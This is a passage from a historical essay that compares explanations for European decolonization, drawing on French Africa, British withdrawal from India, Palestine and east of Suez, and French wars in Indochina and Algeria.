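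Resistance seems to have contributed most, because it turned a successful offensive into a political failure. American pressure affected the speed and terms of the exit. Hirschfeld's argument made both easier to accept and is also the central idea of the second rival view.

### Giving up government to keep influence

Jansen and Osterhammel quote the historian Prasenjit Duara's definition of decolonization, in which colonial powers hand over legal and institutional control to "formally sovereign" states. The word "formally" leaves open how much power changes hands.

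Robinson also helped develop this view. In 1953 he and John Gallagher argued that Victorian Britain had preferred influence without the expense of government, and annexed territory mainly where influence wasn't enough. *Informal Empire*, a history of the term, describes the idea as British political influence, sometimes amounting to control, in places where Britain had no formal sovereignty. In *The Imperialism of Decolonization* (1994), Wm. Roger Louis and Robinson applied the 1953 argument to the end of empire. They contend that American money and power helped sustain the British empire after the Second World War. When colonial government became a provocation, Britain gave it up and, with American help, tried to preserve its trade, bases and alliances through the new states.

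These views mostly concern Britain and the United States, but the logic applies to any colonial power. Suppose a colony is worth 10 to its ruler and another campaign costs 2. If leaving means losing everything, and the ruler ignores any other harm from backing down, fighting is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 20 percent. If friendly successors would preserve 7 of the 10, only 3 is at stake, and the chance of success must be above 67 percent. A ruler can therefore leave without being weary, ashamed or close to defeat.

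Some observers said much the same at the time. In 1957 the economist Paul Baran argued that international companies could work with nationalist leaders, but that stubborn colonial governments would turn those leaders against foreign business. Frantz Fanon, the Martinican writer who joined the Algerian independence movement, saw panic behind European generosity. Wasserman quotes him in *The Politics of Consensual Decolonization*: "Decolonize the Congo, before it turns into another Algeria." Fanon's remark combines the two rival views, in that the rulers wanted to preserve their interests but fear of resistance made them hurry.

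### Guinea and its neighbors, 1958–60

French Africa is the strongest evidence for informal control. In September 1958 de Gaulle held a referendum on a new constitution. Territories that voted yes would govern themselves inside the French Community, while France kept control of foreign policy, defense and the currency. Any territory that voted no would be independent at once, without French help.

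Only Guinea, led by the trade unionist Sékou Touré, voted no, with about 95 percent of the vote against. It became independent on October 2. Within weeks, France pulled out most of its officials, teachers and doctors and cut off aid. Departing staff destroyed files and took equipment. After Guinea created its own currency in 1960, the French secret service flooded the country with forged banknotes, according to Maurice Robert, a senior officer in the service.

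France's treatment of Guinea makes sense if it wanted to keep its influence and show the other territories what would happen if they defied it. A ruler who had merely tired of Africa would have had no reason to act this way. The policy wasn't very successful. Touré found support in Ghana and the Soviet bloc, and stayed in power until his death in 1984. The warning didn't hold the Community together either. Senegal and French Sudan, now Mali, asked for independence in 1959, and de Gaulle agreed that December. By the end of 1960 all twelve remaining African members had become independent, as had Togo and Cameroon, which France had administered under UN supervision.

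France then tried to use treaties to keep the control it had meant to exercise through the Community. In July 1960 Prime Minister Michel Debré wrote to Léon M'ba, the leader of Gabon, that France would grant independence on condition that the new state honor its cooperation agreements. His letter is a very clear private statement of the Louis and Robinson thesis. But Debré couldn't impose the condition everywhere. Ivory Coast and three of its neighbors insisted on independence first and signed agreements the following year, though one of the three, Upper Volta, refused a defense agreement.

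Most of the new states stayed in the franc zone, a group of countries whose currencies were tied to the French franc. Their central banks deposited foreign reserves with the French Treasury, which guaranteed to exchange their currency, the CFA franc, at a fixed rate. Dollars that an exporter in Abidjan earned from cocoa ended up in an account in Paris. French companies could send profits home without worrying about the exchange rate, and France had seats on the central banks' boards. The African states got a stable, convertible currency and low inflation, but they could not devalue on their own when cocoa prices fell. The rate stayed fixed from 1948 until 1994, when France and the African governments halved it.

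The defense agreements gave France bases and, in some cases, first claim on strategic minerals such as uranium. They also allowed presidents to ask for French troops. When soldiers overthrew M'ba in February 1964, French paratroopers put him back in power within two days. France kept a lot of influence over Gabon this way, for much less money than administering it would have taken.

The view that control only changed its form understates what France lost. It could no longer tax its former African colonies, write their laws or appoint their officials. Smith and Jeppesen's volume discusses the trouble the French Union had over making Africans equal with citizens in France, and independence ended that claim on the French budget. Independent governments could also make demands that a colonial governor could have ignored. Mali made France close its bases there in 1961, and left the franc zone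 in 1962 before returning some years later. French troops stood by in 1963 while crowds brought down the president of Congo-Brazzaville, a friend of France. Between 2022 and 2025 Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Chad and Senegal all ended the French military presence on their soil.

The bigger problem with informal control as an explanation is that it doesn't account for the timing. If treaties cost so much less than governors, France should have switched to them in 1950. Instead it designed the Community to avoid independence, then abandoned that design within about two years, after Africans asked for more. In December 1960 the UN General Assembly declared that a territory's lack of preparation was no excuse for delaying its independence, but by then nearly all these states were already free. Informal control explains the terms on which France left well, but explaining the date requires looking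 at pressure from Africans and the example of Algeria, where France was already fighting a war it didn't want to repeat.

### The points in dispute

The three views agree on many of the facts but disagree about what changed first, what the ruler was trying to save, and whether independence changed who held power. Each predicts different evidence.

| | The ruler's resolve gave way | Resistance made rule unworkable | Control changed its form |
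|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Quarrels over money, conscripts or votes at home come before the decision, even if the colony is quiet or the army is winning | Strikes, resignations, unpaid taxes or lost districts come first, and doubts at home follow | Talks with likely successors and drafts of treaties come before the handover |
| What ministers wrote privately | They could hold the territory, but the country or the coalition won't bear it | They can no longer govern it at any reasonable cost | They can protect what matters without governing it |
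| What the ruler kept | Little, or whatever it could save in a hurry | Whatever the new rulers chose to allow | Bases, currency arrangements, investments and friendly governments |

A withdrawal can fit more than one column. The Dutch lost their federal allies before they changed policy, which fits the second column, but Hirschfeld's case for a treaty belongs in the third. Mack's theory could also explain part of the Dutch case, since it doesn't deny that insurgents start the process. The disagreement with Mack is over cases where domestic opposition grew while resistance weakened, because the fighting alone can't explain the change.

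What the ruler kept after independence is the easiest evidence to find and to misread. If it kept a military base, it may have left in order to keep it, or ministers may have thought of the base only later, as a consolation. The difference depends on whether they were planning to keep the base before they agreed to leave.

The surviving records are one-sided, which limits how many of these questions they can settle. Historians of decolonization still rely most on the archives of the former rulers, and Britain kept a large group of colonial files hidden until Kenyan survivors of the Mau Mau repression took it to court. Cabinets usually kept minutes of their worries about money, but a constable who stopped reporting for duty or a villager who stopped paying tax often left no record. The evidence therefore makes the metropole look more decisive than it may have been.

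## Whether money decided it: Britain, 1945–1971

British cabinet papers from these years are full of complaints about money, so bankruptcy has become the popular explanation for the end of the British empire. Strictly, the claim is that Britain lacked the capability to stay because it could not pay. A looser version is that Britain could have paid but lacked the resolve, because it had better uses for the money. The two are easy to confuse because a chancellor who wants to cut a budget will say in either case that the country can't afford the spending.

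### Keynes's warning and the American loan

In August 1945 the economist John Maynard Keynes, then advising the Treasury, warned the new Labour government that it faced a "financial Dunkirk". During the war Britain had sold foreign investments, lost most of its export trade and lived partly on American supplies, which were about to stop. Keynes named the government's overseas spending, much of it on troops and bases, as a main cause of the deficit. In December the United States agreed to lend Britain $3.75 billion. Keynes reckoned that the loan would, in effect, pay for political and military spending abroad rather than food or machinery at home.

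He wanted fewer garrisons, not necessarily fewer colonies. Some of the heaviest bills came from places that were not colonies, such as occupied Germany. The loan also gave ministers time to put off hard choices. Its worst condition required Britain to let foreigners change their current earnings of pounds into dollars. Britain began doing so on July 15, 1947, and stopped five weeks later because it was running out of dollars.

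The prime minister, Clement Attlee, had announced in February that Britain would leave India, so the summer crisis cannot explain that decision. The day after the announcement, the government told Washington that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey. This is probably the clearest case of Britain dropping a commitment because it had run out of money, but neither country was a colony.

Britain was also in debt to the empire. It had agreed to pay for Indian supplies and for Indian troops who fought overseas, and it paid largely in credits held in London, called sterling balances. By the end of the war it owed India about £1.3 billion. Leaving did not cancel the debt. Britain froze the balances and then released them in stages by agreement with the new governments. But the debt removed an old reason for staying. Before the war India had owed money to British investors, who feared that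 a nationalist government wouldn't repay them.

### India: the failing administration

The Indian Civil Service, whose officials ran the districts, had only about a thousand members by 1947, fewer than half of them British. London had stopped recruiting Britons for it during the war. After the elections of 1945–46, Congress politicians governed most of the provinces and controlled the police, who would have had to arrest Congress supporters in any new confrontation. The viceroy, Lord Wavell, told ministers in 1946 that the administration could not hold the country much beyond the spring of 1948, and he drew up a plan to evacuate it province by province.

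In February 1946 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in Bombay over food, pay and racial insults. The mutiny spread to dozens of ships and perhaps 20,000 men, and more than two hundred people died in the riots that followed. Congress and Muslim League leaders persuaded the sailors to surrender within a week. The cabinet had already decided in January to send three ministers to negotiate a transfer of power, so the mutiny can't explain that decision, though it is sometimes credited with ending British rule. Its main effect was probably to make ministers wonder whether the much larger Indian army would obey orders.

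Replacing Indian soldiers with British ones would have taken several extra divisions. Britain could have found them only by taking them from other commands or delaying the release of conscripts who expected to go home. The shortage of money and men mattered only because Britain could no longer rely on India's own officials and soldiers to govern the country. Ronald Robinson's theory that empires depended on local collaborators therefore fits India better than bankruptcy does. Attlee also needed less persuading than most prime ministers would have, since his party had long favored Indian self-government.

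On the last day of 1946 the cabinet agreed to present the exit as the logical conclusion of long-standing constitutional policy, so that it would not seem forced by weakness.

### Palestine: costly, but not ruinous

Britain governed Palestine under a mandate from the League of Nations. After 1945 Jewish underground groups attacked its soldiers, police and offices, mainly because Britain was restricting Jewish immigration. As the mandate ended in May 1948, the British government said that 84,000 troops had been unable to keep order, that 338 British subjects had been killed there since the war, and that the forces in Palestine had cost the taxpayer £100 million.

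Over about three years, that comes to some £35 million a year, against a defense budget of around £900 million. The expense was a nuisance for a government short of foreign currency, but Britain could have kept paying it if ministers had thought Palestine worth keeping. At the start of 1947 the chiefs of staff still wanted to keep it as a base for defending the Middle East. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, referred the problem to the United Nations in February because neither Arabs nor Jews would accept any settlement he proposed.

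In August the chancellor, Hugh Dalton, wrote to Attlee that Britain could not have a secure base "on top of a wasps' nest". He complained that staying took men and money and exposed soldiers to abominable experiences for no good purpose. Jewish fighters had just hanged two British sergeants in reprisal for executions, and anti-Jewish riots had broken out in several British cities. The cabinet decided to leave on September 20, a month after the dollar crisis. Dalton again mentioned the drain on finances, and Attlee told colleagues he saw a close parallel with India.

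Dalton objected to the expense of Palestine after concluding that it was useless as a base. Resistance had already reduced the territory's value to Britain, which made the same expense seem intolerable. The dollar crisis made ministers more impatient and may have brought the decision forward by some months.

### Macmillan's "profit and loss account"

Leaving India and Palestine did not start a general retreat. As Goldsworthy (1994) notes in *The Conservative Government and the End of Empire 1951-1957*, Britain had over fifty other dependencies in 1945, and by the end of 1965 the total had almost halved. Nearly all of those left after 1955. In the late 1940s, when Britain was desperate for dollars, it tried to get more out of its colonies. Malaya's rubber and tin were among the sterling area's best dollar earners, and in 1948 Britain began a twelve-year campaign against communist guerrillas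 there. Being poor made some colonies seem more valuable to Britain, whereas if bankruptcy made empires give up their colonies, Britain should have done so fastest in these years.

Macmillan, who had spent the previous year as chancellor, became prime minister in January 1957, after the failed invasion of Egypt during the Suez crisis. Within three weeks he asked for "something like a profit and loss account" for each colony, to see whether Britain would gain or lose by leaving. He also asked which colonies would soon be ready for independence, or would demand it so insistently that Britain could not refuse.

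*The Cabinet Committee System and the Development of British Colonial Policy, 1951-1964* (Finlayson, 2002) traces the request through the cabinet papers. The colonial secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, first assumed that Macmillan meant self-government when he spoke of independence for colonies that would not become full members of the Commonwealth. The Colonial Office then produced three long memoranda of facts and figures. A committee of officials under the cabinet secretary, Norman Brook, chose to add a general paper, which let the officials press their own views.

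Officials found that the economic considerations "tend to be evenly matched" and were unlikely to settle whether a territory became independent. Britain traded heavily with the colonies, but much of that trade could continue after independence. They thought that holding back a country that was ready for independence would do Britain more economic harm than parting on friendly terms.

They firmly favoured staying on political grounds. Brook's report of September 1957 warned against "premature withdrawal" and said Britain would gain no credit for launching "immature, unstable and impoverished units". It expected only four territories or federations to become independent within ten years. Two of them, the Central African Federation and the West Indies Federation, had broken up by the end of 1963. The report expected significant steps in internal self-government in another fourteen territories.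 Ten of those, including Kenya, Uganda and Tanganyika, had left British rule by September 1967.

Brook's officials had been more realistic in January 1954, when they told ministers that nationalist feeling would mostly set the pace of change and that artificial delay would be disastrous. Lord Swinton, who chaired the ministers' committee, steered it toward his own memorandum, in which Britain decided how fast each colony advanced. By the time the papers reached the full cabinet, the officials' warning was in an appendix.

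So the 1957 review did not change policy. Hyam and Louis (2000), in *The Conservative Government and the End of Empire, 1957-1964*, conclude that officials rebuffed Macmillan, and that any hope he had of moving faster had to wait until he won the election of October 1959. Macmillan had planned less than some suspect. They think he had already decided to leave and wanted the accounts as cover, but in June 1958 he chaired a meeting of ministers on Britain's place in the world, at which officials proposed that any cuts should fall on civil spending at home before spending overseas. According to Finlayson, only the chancellor, Derick Heathcoat Amory, dissented, because he thought Britain was trying to do too much in too many directions.

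Earlier that year another committee had noted that British Honduras, now Belize, had no economic or strategic value. It concluded that Britain should stay anyway, because leaving would create a vacuum and unsettle other colonies, so money does not seem to have decided its advice.

### What the colonies cost

In November 1957 a minister told Parliament that net spending on the colonies from British government funds had been £47.3 million in 1956–57 (Hansard, 1957). A member pointed out in the same exchange that £150 million was equal to a shilling in the pound on income tax. By that measure, colonial spending was equal to less than four pence in the pound, at 240 pence to the pound.

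The other figures in the table, except national income, come from a cabinet discussion of spending cuts in early January 1957. The Cabinet Secretary's notes of the discussion are in the National Archives. Most of these figures are estimates for the coming year, so the comparison is rough.

| Item | £ million a year | Multiple of colonial spending |
|---|---|---|
| Net spending on the colonies | 47.3 | 1 |
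| Farm subsidies | 285 | 6 |
| National Health Service | 540 | 11 |
| Defense, before a proposed cut of 200 | 1,550 | 33 |
| National income | about 18,000 | about 380 |

In 1956–57 the colonies cost Britain about a quarter of 1 percent of national income, and that was not an unusually cheap year. A parliamentary answer in Hansard (1957) put all British government grants, loans and official investment in the colonies from 1946 to 1956 at £345 million, less than a quarter of what Britain was spending on defense in a single year.

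The colonies may even have been lending to Britain overall. Their governments, banks and marketing boards, which bought crops from farmers and sold them abroad, kept reserves in London. By the mid-1950s these reserves came to well over £1 billion, having grown by considerably more than £345 million since the war. They supported the pound while African cocoa farmers waited for their money.

The £47.3 million leaves out the cost of most of the soldiers. Finlayson reports that in 1956 Britain was spending £51 million a year on its forces in eastern Asia and only £9.5 million on civil purposes there. The expensive part of the empire was in the defense budget, although some of those troops would have been in Asia for the Cold War even if Britain had owned nothing there.

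The officials found that gains and losses were evenly matched, so V in the earlier inequality was small and a long war was hard to justify. This explains why Britain resisted so little in most of Africa, but not why it left in the early 1960s, because the balance had been much the same in 1957.

By the end of 1959, staying had become more likely to lead to serious violence. In March of that year, guards at the Hola camp in Kenya beat eleven prisoners to death, and police and soldiers killed about fifty Africans during an emergency in Nyasaland, now Malawi. Goldsworthy (1968), in *Colonial Affairs in British Politics, 1945-1959*, thought Macmillan and his new colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, had recognized that keeping to the old pace of decolonization would cause more unrest than Britain could contain. Macleod later said that any other policy would have led to terrible bloodshed. Some ministers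 disagreed with these forecasts, but the forecasts fit the timing of Britain's withdrawal far better than the colonial accounts do.

### Whether the empire ever paid

Economic historians have tried to draw up a similar balance sheet for the whole empire. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura surveyed this work in *Balance Sheets for the Acquisition, Retention and Loss of European Empires Overseas* (1998). They suggest comparing the flows of goods, people and money within the home economy, between the home country and its colonies, and between the home country and the rest of the world. Before 1914, in every European country with usable data, links with the rest of the world mattered much more than links with the empire. They judge that in a world of free trade, empires were "at best economically irrelevant" to Europe's long-run growth. Trade within empires became more important after 1914, but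 O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura regard it as a poor substitute for open trade.

Britain gained more from its empire than most colonial powers did, and for longer. But *Imperial Measurement*, published by the IEA, a free-market think tank, estimates that colonial profits could have financed only about 7 to 15 percent of British investment, and that much of the trade would have taken place without an empire. In a critique of such estimates, Balachandran (1990) discusses the familiar argument that a third to two-fifths of Britain's overseas investment before 1914 went to the empire, and only a tenth of the total went to colonies without self-government.

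These figures depend on guesses about what would have happened without the empire. Anyone who says Britain would have traded with India anyway has to assume that an independent India would have built railways, kept its tariffs low and bought Lancashire cloth. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura concede that an empire's influence on domestic policy can hardly be quantified, and that debates about its influence on politics, culture and tastes can't be resolved. Military help is also hard to price. More than two million Indians served in the Second World War, and trade figures don't show what Britain would have done without them.

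A national balance of British costs and benefits also hides the gains of a colonial lobby that included shipping lines and families with sons in the colonial service. It leaves out the people under colonial rule, including the roughly three million Bengalis who died in the famine of 1943. The biggest problem for explaining withdrawal is that these studies average over decades. If the empire was already a poor investment in 1900, its poor return can't explain why Britain left in 1960.

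### Conscription, devaluation and the bases east of Suez

In April 1957 the defense minister, Duncan Sandys, announced the end of conscription. The last men would be called up in 1960, and the forces would shrink from about 690,000 to 375,000. Finlayson points out that the government did this in the wrong order, changing the forces before it had reconsidered what they were for. Britain kept its commitments and hoped to meet them more cheaply, with nuclear weapons and troops who could fly to trouble spots. A smaller army could not handle several wars like the one in Kenya at once, which was a reason for caution in Africa. The new army was also all volunteers, which weakened the pressure that Merom considers decisive. In the 1960s Britain fought Indonesian forces in Borneo and insurgents in Aden with professional soldiers, and neither war became a major issue at home.

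By 1964 most of the large colonies were independent, but Britain still kept an expensive chain of bases and garrisons in Aden, the Persian Gulf, Malaysia and Singapore, which the British called "east of Suez". Money is most convincing as an explanation for the withdrawal from these bases, though at first the weak pound helped to keep Britain there. In September 1965 the United States organized support for sterling, on the understanding that Britain would not devalue or abandon its commitments in Asia. Historians disagree about how explicit the bargain was.

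The Labour government under Harold Wilson nevertheless began to pull back well before devaluation. In February 1966 it announced that it would leave the Aden base by 1968 and build no new aircraft carriers. The head of the navy, David Luce, and the navy minister both resigned. In July 1967 the government said it would halve its forces in Malaysia and Singapore by 1970–71 and leave its bases there in the mid-1970s. The last troops left Aden on November 29, 1967, after a mutiny by local forces and the collapse of the federation Britain had meant to leave in charge. As late as 1962, officials had said that defense interests ruled out independence for Aden before 1970.

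On November 18, 1967, the government devalued the pound from $2.80 to $2.40. James Callaghan moved from the Treasury to the Home Office, and the new chancellor, Roy Jenkins, wanted large spending cuts quickly. The cabinet argued over them at eight meetings in the first half of January 1968. Jenkins and Wilson proposed leaving Southeast Asia and the Gulf by March 1971. The foreign, Commonwealth and defense secretaries asked for another year, and Callaghan supported them. The cabinet backed Jenkins, then moved the date to the end of 1971 after protests from Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew.

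The same package brought back charges for medical prescriptions, which Labour had abolished, and delayed raising the school-leaving age. Labour members of Parliament would not have accepted this if the government had spared the bases from cuts. Devaluation therefore had its effect partly through the kind of domestic quarrel that Mack describes. In Southeast Asia, it brought forward by several years a withdrawal the government had already announced.

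In the Gulf, by contrast, the crisis did change the decision. In November 1967 a Foreign Office minister, Goronwy Roberts, toured the region assuring its rulers that Britain would stay, and in January he went back to tell them it was leaving. But the saving was small, because keeping forces there cost roughly £12 million a year. Nor did Britain leave because nobody would pay. The ruler of Abu Dhabi offered to help, but the defense secretary, Denis Healey, turned him down, saying that British soldiers should not become mercenaries for sheikhs.

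Christie (2004), in *'Britain's Crisis of Confidence'*, questions the common belief that imperial sentiment ruled the British establishment until devaluation forced it to face facts. Government departments had been reviewing Britain's overseas role since 1959, and the Treasury had been pressing to end that role in the Middle East. Finlayson read many of the earlier reviews and thinks they achieved very little. Christie and Finlayson can both be right, because the reviews made officials familiar with the case for leaving but did not make any minister act on it.

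Ministers' priorities had also changed. The historian John Young notes that the British first looked for savings in NATO, but that by 1968 Wilson's government was set on a European future and eager to give up Britain's world role. Later events also count against the idea that the pound alone caused the withdrawal. Britain's trade and payments had moved into surplus by 1970, when the Conservatives returned to office after promising to reconsider the withdrawal. They kept a small force in Singapore but still left the Gulf on schedule in December 1971.

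### Why British politics stayed quiet

Britain gave up most of its empire without a coup or a settler revolt on its own soil, and no government fell over the independence of a colony. Suez brought down Prime Minister Anthony Eden, but that was a failed invasion of a sovereign country. *The decolonizing metropole* (2000) attributes the calm to governments keeping domestic affairs separate from transitions overseas, so that the loss of colonies did not become tied to national decline.

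The separation was partly constitutional. Kenya's settlers, about 60,000 people, elected no members to the House of Commons, and Kenya had never legally been part of Britain. At independence Britain helped pay to buy out many of their farms, which reduced what they stood to lose. Most voters had little connection with the colonies. A government survey in 1948 found that about half of the public could not name one. Conscripts served in Malaya, Kenya and Cyprus, but so few were killed that most families never knew one. Politicians could also present each colony's independence as a promotion to membership of the Commonwealth.

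Britain's parties mostly agreed on colonial policy in the 1940s, but in the 1950s they argued in Parliament over Cyprus and especially Central Africa, where Labour sided with Africans against a settler-dominated federation. Goldsworthy found few cases in which parties or pressure groups at home directly changed policy, because the government and colonial leaders did the main bargaining in private.

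But he also found that Conservative leaders avoided rash moves in the settler colonies before 1959 because they knew how many of their own members sympathized with the settlers. That pressure left little evidence because it stopped proposals from being made. The 1959 election brought in a younger group of Conservatives who cared less about the settlers, and Macleod could then move quickly. Right-wing members formed the Monday Club in 1961 to protest, but they were too few to stop him.

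Rhodesia might have ended the quiet in Britain over decolonization. It had more than 200,000 white settlers with their own government and armed forces, and many people in Britain had relatives there. When its leaders declared independence in 1965, Wilson had already ruled out using force against them. He had a tiny majority in Parliament and could not be sure how British officers would react if ordered to fire on people many of them regarded as their own.

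## Whether conscription and public opinion decided it: France in Indochina and Algeria

France found it much harder than Britain to keep the loss of its colonies out of domestic politics. Miles Kahler (1984), in *Decolonization in Britain and France*, argues that by the 1950s overseas colonies mattered little to either economy, so the choice to keep or leave them was political. In Britain empire divided people by class, while in France it was a question of the nation's standing. British leaders, unlike French leaders, could also usually assume that their officials in the colonies would carry out a change of policy.

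France fought two long wars to keep its colonies, first in Indochina (now Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia) and then in Algeria. The two wars are a rough test of Merom's theory that democracies give up small wars when they depend on their own citizens to fight. France kept its conscripts out of Indochina but sent most of a generation of young men to Algeria, so the theory suggests the Algerian war should have been much shorter. Yet each war lasted about seven and a half years from the outbreak of full-scale fighting to the cease-fire.

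### Two wars and two armies

French law kept conscripts from metropolitan France out of Indochina, so France fought there with professional soldiers, volunteers, the Foreign Legion, Africans and large numbers of Indochinese. Mack puts the expeditionary force at nearly 200,000 men by 1954, and less than a third of them came from metropolitan France. This law did not protect colonial subjects. *Colonialism on the Cheap* (Cogneau, Dupraz and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of the soldiers France raised in its colonies after 1912 were conscripts, and that many fought in other colonies.

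The dead were therefore mostly men whose families had no vote in France. *Casualties, Indochina War*, from a historical dictionary at the Université du Québec à Montréal, gives one historian's total of 112,032 dead on the French side, nearly two-thirds of them Indochinese. Official figures are lower, about 89,000, because they exclude men who died in captivity after the armistice. About 21,000 of the dead came from metropolitan France.

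French families bore the burden of the war in Algeria. According to *Histoire de la guerre d'Algérie 1954-1962*, France sent nearly two million soldiers there between 1955 and 1962, including most of the men born between 1932 and 1943 who were liable for service.

| | Indochina, 1946–54 | Algeria, 1954–62 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of troops | Volunteers, Foreign Legion, Africans, Indochinese | French conscripts, with professionals and Algerian auxiliaries |
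| Troops at the peak | Nearly 200,000, plus the armies of the local allied states | At least 400,000 |
| Time served | A tour of about two years | 18 months by law, but often 27 or more |
| Deaths on the French side | 89,000 to 112,000 | About 25,000, roughly half of them conscripts |
| Share of all French public spending on the empire, 1833–1962 | One-fifth | One-half |
| Who paid for the war | France about 70 percent, the United States most of the rest | France |

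The spending shares come from Cogneau and colleagues. They cover the conquests as well as the final wars, though the final wars account for much of the total.

### Indochina: a war few people followed

In July 1947, 37 percent of French people thought their country should restore order in Indochina and keep fighting. That share fell to 19 percent in July 1949, rose to 27 percent in October 1950, then fell to 15 percent in May 1953 and 7 percent in February 1954, according to Ifop's *1945-1954 : La Guerre d'Indochine* (2014), a collection of the polling institute's old surveys. By February 1954, 42 percent wanted to negotiate with the Vietminh and another 18 percent wanted to bring the troops home. People answered in their own words and Ifop grouped the answers a little differently each time, so the smaller changes may not reflect real shifts in opinion, but the fall from 37 to 7 percent is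 too large to explain that way.

Conscription can't have caused this, since there was none. Most people weren't following the war closely either. In February 1954 only 23 percent read the news from Indochina regularly, and 32 percent never did. Events on the battlefield seem to have had some influence on public opinion. In April 1951, after General Jean de Lattre de Tassigny had won several victories, more people wanted to send reinforcements than to withdraw.

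Governments ignored this opinion for years. In July 1949 about half of respondents already wanted to stop the war or pull out, but France fought on for another five years. Few voters cared much about the war, so disappointing them did ministers little political harm.

The war's cost was harder to ignore. UQAM's *Financial Cost of Indochina War, France* puts it at about 3,000 billion francs in total at 1953 values, of which France paid around 70 percent. Mack writes that the United States was paying most of it, which fits only the last stage of the war. In August 1953 the French government asked Washington to raise its contribution to 80 percent for the following year. Costs had risen sharply after 1949, when the Communists took power in China and began arming the Vietminh. France was also rearming in Europe and had to triple its military budget between 1948 and 1952.

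UQAM's account overstates the case when it concludes that France could no longer afford the Indochina war from 1953. Cogneau and colleagues estimate that military spending on the empire reached about 4 percent of French GDP at the height of that war and again during the Algerian war, so France soon found the money for a second war on the same scale. And if money had been the main obstacle, more American aid should have made France readier to continue. The United States agreed to provide another $385 million in September 1953, but France signed an armistice ten months later.

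Indochina had also lost much of its value. UQAM's *Economy of War, France* reports that French private assets there fell by two-thirds in real terms between 1943 and 1954, with most of the capital moving to North and West Africa. The businesses with the most reason to lobby for the war were already moving their money out before the army withdrew.

### What France lost at Dien Bien Phu

Dien Bien Phu is the hardest case for the claim that the colonial powers were never defeated militarily. In November 1953 French paratroopers occupied the remote valley in northwestern Vietnam, hoping to block the road to Laos and draw the Vietminh into open battle. The Vietminh hauled heavy guns over the mountains, dug them into the surrounding hills and opened fire on March 13, 1954. Within about two weeks they had closed the airstrip, so supplies could arrive only by parachute, and the garrison fell on May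 7.

Mack's figure of 3 percent of French forces is accurate only if those forces include the armies of the allied Indochinese states, many of whose soldiers had little training. *Diên Biên Phu*, a study on the French military history site Theatrum Belli, puts the loss at 15,172 men, or 3.3 percent of a total of 450,000 that includes those armies. The loss was about 8 percent of the expeditionary force of nearly 200,000, and it included several of the paratroop and Legion battalions that France used as its mobile reserve.

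The damage spread beyond the valley. UQAM's *Desertion, French Union Forces* records 1,156 desertions by Indochinese regulars in the French forces in 1953 and roughly ten times as many in 1954, mostly in the first half of the year. French commanders began to fear for the Red River delta around Hanoi, which held most of northern Vietnam's people and rice. At the end of June they abandoned its southern part. General Henri Navarre, the commander in chief, had lost confidence even earlier. American intelligence reports discussed in Theatrum Belli's *La guerre d'Indochine vue par la CIA* describe him pleading for a quick and complete cease-fire well before the garrison fell.

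However, France had already decided to negotiate. On February 18, more than three weeks before the battle began, it agreed with Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union to discuss Indochina at a conference in Geneva. Navarre's orders had been to strengthen France's position for a political settlement without spending more. The defeat changed how much France could ask for and how long a French government could take to reach a settlement.

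The French government fell on June 12. Pierre Mendès France, a longtime critic of the war, became prime minister and promised to resign if he had not reached a settlement by July 20. He said he would ask Parliament to send conscripts if the talks failed. France had more men to send, but ministers had avoided sending conscripts for eight years. The negotiators reached a settlement a few hours after the deadline and divided Vietnam in two. In Ifop's next poll, 58 percent called the terms the best France could have hoped for in the circumstances, and only 11 percent called them a surrender.

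So France suffered a military defeat in northern Vietnam, and by the summer of 1954 it probably couldn't have held the north with the army it had there. It could have raised a larger army. Mack is right that politics prevented this, but he makes the battle sound like little more than a shock to morale.

When the last French troops left Vietnam in April 1956, few people in France noticed. Cadeau, in *La guerre d'Indochine*, repeats another historian's observation that the magazine *Paris Match* gave 37 pages to Grace Kelly's wedding and did not mention the departure. By then France was sending reservists to Algeria.

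### The protests of 1956

Guy Mollet, a Socialist who had campaigned for peace in Algeria, became prime minister in early 1956. On February 6 settlers in Algiers pelted him with tomatoes, and he dropped the liberal general he had chosen to govern the territory. In March Parliament gave him special powers by 455 votes to 76, with the Communists voting in favor. He then recalled reservists, kept conscripts in uniform beyond their normal term and roughly doubled the army in Algeria to about 400,000 men by the end of the year.

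The recalled men had already done their military service, and many had jobs, wives and children. Some had refused to board trains in the autumn of 1955, and the protests spread in the spring of 1956. Soldiers pulled emergency brakes and fought the police, and supporters blocked railway lines. In Grenoble, a large crowd tried to stop a troop train on May 18. The same day, the FLN ambushed a patrol of recalled soldiers near Palestro, east of Algiers, and killed about twenty of them.

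Ifop's *De 1955 à 1959, l'évolution de l'opinion sur la situation en Algérie* (2014) suggests that the protesters had many sympathizers. In April 1956, 48 percent of respondents opposed sending most conscripts to Algeria even if the government thought it necessary, while 37 percent supported it. Calling up extra age groups was just as unpopular. Respondents also opposed a tax increase to restore peace in Algeria, by 48 percent to 34 percent.

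But the men went anyway, and by late summer the protests had mostly stopped, partly because neither the Socialists nor the Communists would organize them. This should have been the best case for Merom's theory, since the state had just begun to demand service from ordinary families. Yet the war continued for almost six more years.

Conscription made the war matter to voters, but slowly, perhaps partly because so few of the soldiers died. About 25,000 of the two million died, or roughly one in eighty, and more than a third of the deaths were from accidents or illness. When Ifop asked people in January 1958 to name their most important personal problem, only 3 percent named Algeria. By February 1959 the figure had risen to 14 percent, making Algeria the second most common answer. The army had then been there at full strength for more than two years.

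Mass protest came later still. Students and trade unions held large demonstrations for peace in October 1960, after de Gaulle had publicly accepted that Algerians could choose independence. The biggest crowds filled Paris in February 1962, five weeks before the cease-fire, for the funeral of people whom police had killed at a demonstration. These crowds can hardly have caused a policy that was nearly complete, though they made it harder to reverse.

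### An army that was winning and a government that fell

After the Battle of Algiers in 1957, the army built an electrified fence along the Tunisian border to cut the FLN's fighters inside Algeria off from their bases abroad. FLN units that tried to cross it in early 1958 suffered heavy losses. The largest battle, near Souk-Ahras, began on April 28 and involved more than a thousand FLN fighters, according to Chemins de mémoire's *1958 A new Republic at war*, a French government history page. It was a clear French victory and the last battle on that scale.

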